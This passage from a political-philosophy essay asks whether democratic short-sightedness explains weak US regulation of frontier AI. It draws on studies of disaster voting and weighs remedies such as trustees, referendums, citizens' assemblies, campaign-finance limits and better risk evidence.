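Thompson also separates presentism from people's neglect of their own future. A voter who won't pay for a levee that would protect her house in 20 years is being imprudent, and an official can appeal to her own interest. That appeal fails if the levee would protect only people born in the next century. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney treats both as harms of political myopia, because governments have duties to people alive now and to those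 who come later.

Many people expect advanced AI within their own lifetimes, so their caution about it is mostly evidence that they are prudent about their own survival. People can be cautious in this way and still care little about those who will be alive in 2150.

In *Future Publics*, MacKenzie (2013) distinguishes five arguments that writers often run together:

1. Short electoral cycles reward officials for quick results.
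2. Citizens are myopic, and officials obey them.
3. Powerful businesses want profits soon, and they dominate policy.
4. Long-term problems are too complex for most citizens to judge.
5. Future people cannot take part in today's decisions.

Only the argument about short-sighted citizens depends on voters discounting the future. If voters turned out to be far-sighted about AI, the arguments about electoral cycles, business and future people would be unaffected.

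MacKenzie gives an example of how electoral cycles could make a government short-sighted even when its voters are not. A government can afford either an economic stimulus or a plan to improve education. The two cost the same, both would work, and voters like them equally. The stimulus would produce visible results within a four-year term. The education plan would take 15 to 30 years, and by then another party might have abandoned it or taken the credit. The government therefore has more reason to choose the stimulus, even though its voters are willing to wait.

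He also argues that citizens and business can't both be to blame when democracies neglect the future, because blaming citizens assumes that governments obey ordinary people, while blaming business assumes that they don't obey them enough. This is right about a single decision if officials listen to only one group. But officials can give some weight to each, and they can follow voters on pensions and companies on AI. So proof that donors shaped AI policy would not show that voters are patient.

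Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, asks when elected governments accept costs now for later benefits. He describes three hurdles. The first is electoral risk, because voters have limited attention. The second is prediction, because a policy's long-term effects are complex. The third is institutional capacity, a government's ability to get an investment past organized groups. MacKenzie explains that a group may resist paying for a long-term investment if it can instead win a policy that shifts resources its way.

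Jacobs argues that what voters notice matters as well as what they value. In the United States, a law requiring tests of frontier models would struggle at all three hurdles because few people vote on the subject, experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and 41 senators can block a bill.

### What voters reward after a disaster

The strongest evidence that voters are short-sighted comes from US spending on natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. It compares each county's vote with federal disaster spending there in the previous three years, and separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

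A flood-prone county may differ from a dry one in many ways that affect its politics, so Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time. They also controlled for national swings, disaster damage, and how the county had voted four years earlier.

Voters rewarded relief spending. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra calculated that one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes. Its estimated effect is slightly below zero, and even the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about 15% of the estimate for relief.

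This would not matter much if preparedness were a waste of money, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its value. They found that 1% more spending on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That sounds tiny, but the damage was far larger than the spending:

- Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, and 0.105% of that is about $49 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, and 1% of that is $6.7 million.
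- Dividing $49 million by $6.7 million gives a little over $7 of damage avoided for each dollar.

Flood defenses last longer than one election cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in total. Statistical error in the damage figure alone implies a range from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, so the next project might be worth less than past ones. Even $3 would be a good return, yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

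### What the disaster study can show

Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic", but their own tests count against the simplest version of that charge, that voters have short memories. Spending in the last year before an election had an effect similar to that of spending over three years, when short memories should have made the recent spending matter more. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes, which suggests that voters weren't withholding credit just because many projects outlast the president who started them.

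The form of the spending did matter. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not, although it too came after the disaster. Voters may therefore have been rewarding checks rather than relief in general. Preparedness is almost always shared, as with a levee, and only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The study can't show whether people would reward a preparedness check, such as a grant to strengthen their own roof. A voter who gives no credit for roads that the government has already cleared is not discounting the future, but she may be overlooking benefits that she shares with everybody.

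*Learning about Voter Rationality* raises a more general problem with inferring irrationality from votes. Rational voters can change their votes after an event outside a politician's control, because the event gives them a chance to learn about the politician. After a hurricane, they can see whether a president can organize help. They learn little from a new levee until a flood tests it. They might reward relief because they learn more from it, even if they value prevention just as highly.

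If that were the whole explanation, voters should have given credit for earlier preparations in places where disasters later struck. Healy and Malhotra looked for this pattern and did not find it. But in two of the four elections they tested, 1996 and 2004, the other party had held the White House when the government paid for those preparations, so voters had no reason to credit the incumbent for them.

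People have also voted for prevention when asked directly. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 1E, which let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. It won majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the spending would not directly protect. But public concern may fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, though that probably explains only part of the fall.

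### Credit for an AI disaster that never happens

Polls on AI resemble Proposition 1E, because in both, people say directly whether they want a precaution. Elections for office are more like the ones Healy and Malhotra studied. A person can tell a pollster that she wants frontier models tested and then give no credit to the official who arranged the testing.

Suppose a law requires such tests, and a laboratory discovers that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer fixes the problem before releasing the model. Nobody dies, and few people hear about the problem, but customers do notice that the model arrived three months late. To get credit, the official would have to convince voters of what would have happened without the law.

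Fear of blame should make elected officials more cautious, but perhaps only slightly. A president might see a 4% chance of a major AI accident during her term and believe that mandatory tests would halve it. If an accident would lose her party 10 points at the next election, the tests would save it 0.2 points on average (0.02 × 10). But if annoyance at delays from testing would lose the party half a point, requiring the tests would lose it votes overall, even if most voters say they favor them.

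Officials may find it easier to take credit for AI safeguards than for levees. The public heard about it when OpenAI canceled a model over safety concerns in September 2026, whereas a flood that a levee holds back gets little attention. A government laboratory could publish a list of the dangerous flaws it had found. But officials who seek credit may prefer safeguards that people can see to those that work best. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have spent too much on airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it is so visible. For the same reason, an official might choose a widely advertised "off switch" over regular audits that nobody hears about.

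### Four readings of the AI case

There are at least four ways to read the evidence on AI. They differ on whether voters discount the future (premise 1 of the argument from democratic myopia), whether officials follow voters (premise 2), and whether policy neglects long-term risks as a result.

| Reading | What it denies | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Voters are myopic after all | Neither premise | Support for AI safeguards drops when people learn that the harm is decades away or that they must pay now |
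| Voters are cautious but inattentive | Premise 1, and premise 2 except on issues that decide votes | Officials become more cautious once AI starts to decide votes |
| Elites and funders are short-sighted | Both premises | Officials stay permissive even when voters pay attention, especially on rules that would cost companies the most |
| Nobody is short-sighted, and people disagree about where the risk lies | Both premises and the conclusion | Officials accept safeguards that don't help rivals, and change their minds when the evidence changes |

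Voters could still be myopic if their caution about AI is fear of layoffs and electricity bills. That explanation fits the White House's March 2026 framework, which offered more on children and household budgets than on frontier AI. But if officials follow voters, even impatient voters should get what they want. Most Americans want more regulation now, some for very immediate reasons, and Congress has passed no general law. Anyone who defends premise 1 this way therefore has to explain why officials haven't followed voters, as premise 2 says they do.

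If voters are cautious but inattentive, it makes sense that several governors turned against data centers while few officials felt similar pressure over model testing. Someone who thinks democracy is short-sighted could accept this and still claim to be right, because officials can ignore a voter's concern for the distant future if she never votes on it. But attention can change within weeks, as it did after Katrina, while a deep preference for the present presumably can't. The inattention explanation is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any inaction to inattention and any action to attention. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance how prominent AI must become before they would expect a law.

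The White House's position fits the argument that elites and funders are to blame, since industry has the best access there and policy is furthest from public opinion. But "short-sighted" may be the wrong word for investors who put billions into companies that may not make a profit for years. Their interests could differ from the public's because other people would suffer most of the harm if a model caused a disaster. Short electoral cycles don't explain the president's position well either, since Trump cannot run again but has been less cautious than many officials who face an election.

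Finally, officials and voters may both look ahead but fear different things. The administration took the dangers of frontier AI more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, as one would expect if it responded to evidence. But fear of China doesn't easily explain why it approved Nvidia's chip sales there. An official who mainly feared China would also have little reason to oppose requiring developers to report safety incidents, since this would hardly slow them down. This explanation fits some members of Congress better than it fits the administration.

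More than one of these readings can be true, because they can describe different people. A voter who fears for her job, a senator who fears China and a donor who fears lower profits may all influence the same bill.

### What one issue can prove

Someone who believes democracies are short-sighted can concede that voters are far-sighted about AI and still hold the general view that democracies tend to neglect long-term risks. If voters are short-sighted on eight issues out of ten, AI may be one of the other two. AI is also a poor test of that view, because it attracted attention precisely when its polls looked surprising.

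Public opinion on climate change shows why the choice of issue and policy matters. MacKenzie cites a survey from the 2000s in which large majorities of Americans supported stricter fuel-efficiency standards, but only 31% supported a tax on businesses with heavy emissions and 17% a higher gasoline tax. People seemed willing to take precautions until they would feel the cost too directly. Mandatory tests of AI models resemble the fuel standards, since companies would pay first. A closer equivalent of the gasoline tax would be a $5 monthly fee on every chatbot subscription to pay for the tests. If people still supported testing when asked about that fee, their answers would be better evidence of long-term concern than any of the current polls.

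Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, writes that democratic governments vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in long-term social goods. Elections and human psychology are common to all democracies, so neither can explain why some invest more than others. This is a weakness in the general thesis itself. The AI case is more useful as one observation about when democracies neglect the future than as an answer to whether they do.

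To test the argument fairly, researchers would list long-term risks, such as pandemics, floods, pension shortfalls and AI, before looking at any polls. For each risk, they would then compare how much voters were willing to pay for precautions with what officials did. If voters were usually less willing than officials, the argument that democracy is short-sighted would be well supported, whatever the result for AI.

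### Trustees for the future

Each reading suggests a different remedy, and the remedy for one can do harm if another is true. If voters are myopic, the obvious response is to give some power to people who don't depend on their votes. Thompson proposes trustees outside ordinary politics, modeled partly on the tribunes who protected common people in the Roman Republic. The trustees could temporarily halt an action by the legislature or the executive, and a court would then review their challenge. They could also require governments to publish "posterity impact statements" justifying harm to future citizens' ability to govern themselves.

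Thompson proposes trustees who would protect only future citizens' ability to govern themselves, because nobody knows what else those citizens will want. If these trustees existed today, they could presumably challenge a policy that risked handing political decisions to machines, but not one that merely left future people poorer. To deal with AI risk more broadly, a government would need something like an independent safety agency whose experts served long terms and could delay a dangerous model.

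*Technocratic myopia* argues that unelected expert bodies may also be short-sighted because of how they justify their authority, what they count as knowledge and how they organize their work. An AI agency might, for example, concentrate on harms it can measure this year because that work is easiest to defend before a committee. A short-sighted electorate would also have little reason to keep such a body. Israel created a commission for future generations and later abandoned it.

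A more serious objection, specific to AI, is that if the public is more cautious than its officials, an agency free to ignore the public is also free of the main pressure for caution. In the United States, the president would probably nominate the agency's members. Trump could have chosen people who shared his views, and they might have stayed in office long after him.

### Referendums and citizens' assemblies

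If voters are cautious but inattentive, they only need a chance to decide on AI separately from other issues, not guardians to decide for them. A referendum provides that chance. As MacKenzie points out, it takes electoral calculations out of the decision, so no politician has to get credit for preventing a disaster. Proposition 1E and the local votes on data centers suggest that people will support precautions in a referendum even when they don't choose candidates on that basis.

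Referendums have practical limits, however. The United States has no national ones, so people could vote on frontier AI only in some states, and Congress could preempt the result. Whoever drafted the ballot could also largely determine the outcome through the wording of the options. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI, for example, was far lower when the AI Policy Institute offered guardrails as the alternative.

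A citizens' assembly could reduce this problem by studying the options first. Its members are ordinary people, chosen more or less at random, who hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation. An assembly would also help if elites and funders were to blame, because its members never face re-election and need no donors. British Columbia convened one to consider changing its electoral system. Thompson reports that nearly all the members became competent in a technical subject and concentrated on the long-term good of the province.

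But an assembly can usually only recommend. British Columbia put its assembly's proposal to a referendum in 2005, and about 58% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required, so the province kept its old voting system. An assembly on AI would also depend heavily on whoever chose its expert witnesses, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

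### Limits on political money

Campaign-finance reform is a more direct response to short-sighted funders. MacKenzie notes that most other developed democracies restrict corporate donations and election spending more strictly than the United States does. Britain is one of them, and its government has still not passed the AI law it promised. Limits on spending would also restrict Public First, which supports stronger safeguards and outspent its main rival in 2026. They would be hard to enact because the US Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech.

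Companies could still influence officials by threatening to leave. MacKenzie argues that this threat is credible mainly from businesses that can move easily, such as firms whose main asset is knowledge. Businesses with heavy infrastructure are less mobile. AI developers fit both descriptions, since their data centers can't move but their researchers and trained models can. Governments could resist such threats by agreeing on common rules, and the G20 agreement that Prime Minister Burnham wants might serve that purpose. Without common rules, a country that reformed its campaign finance laws might still hesitate to regulate.

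### Better evidence about the risk

If people disagree mainly about where the risk lies, changing who decides will not settle much. People need better evidence, such as results from independent tests, reports of safety incidents and public forecasts that others can check. Opponents of mandatory testing could estimate how many months it would delay American developers and how far Chinese developers would advance in that time. Supporters could say which dangerous abilities they expect the tests to find, and by when. After two years, both sides could compare their forecasts with what happened. If voters are inattentive, incident reports would also help by giving them specific events to notice.

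Evidence doesn't always lead to action. In January 2005, experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took large-scale action only after Katrina flooded New Orleans. An AI disaster vivid enough to end the argument might be one that tests could have prevented.

Much of the evidence would also have to come from the companies, which can refuse to give US officials early access to their models. Officials who think the risk is small have little reason to demand information that might prove them wrong, so better evidence may depend on the rules the two sides are arguing about.
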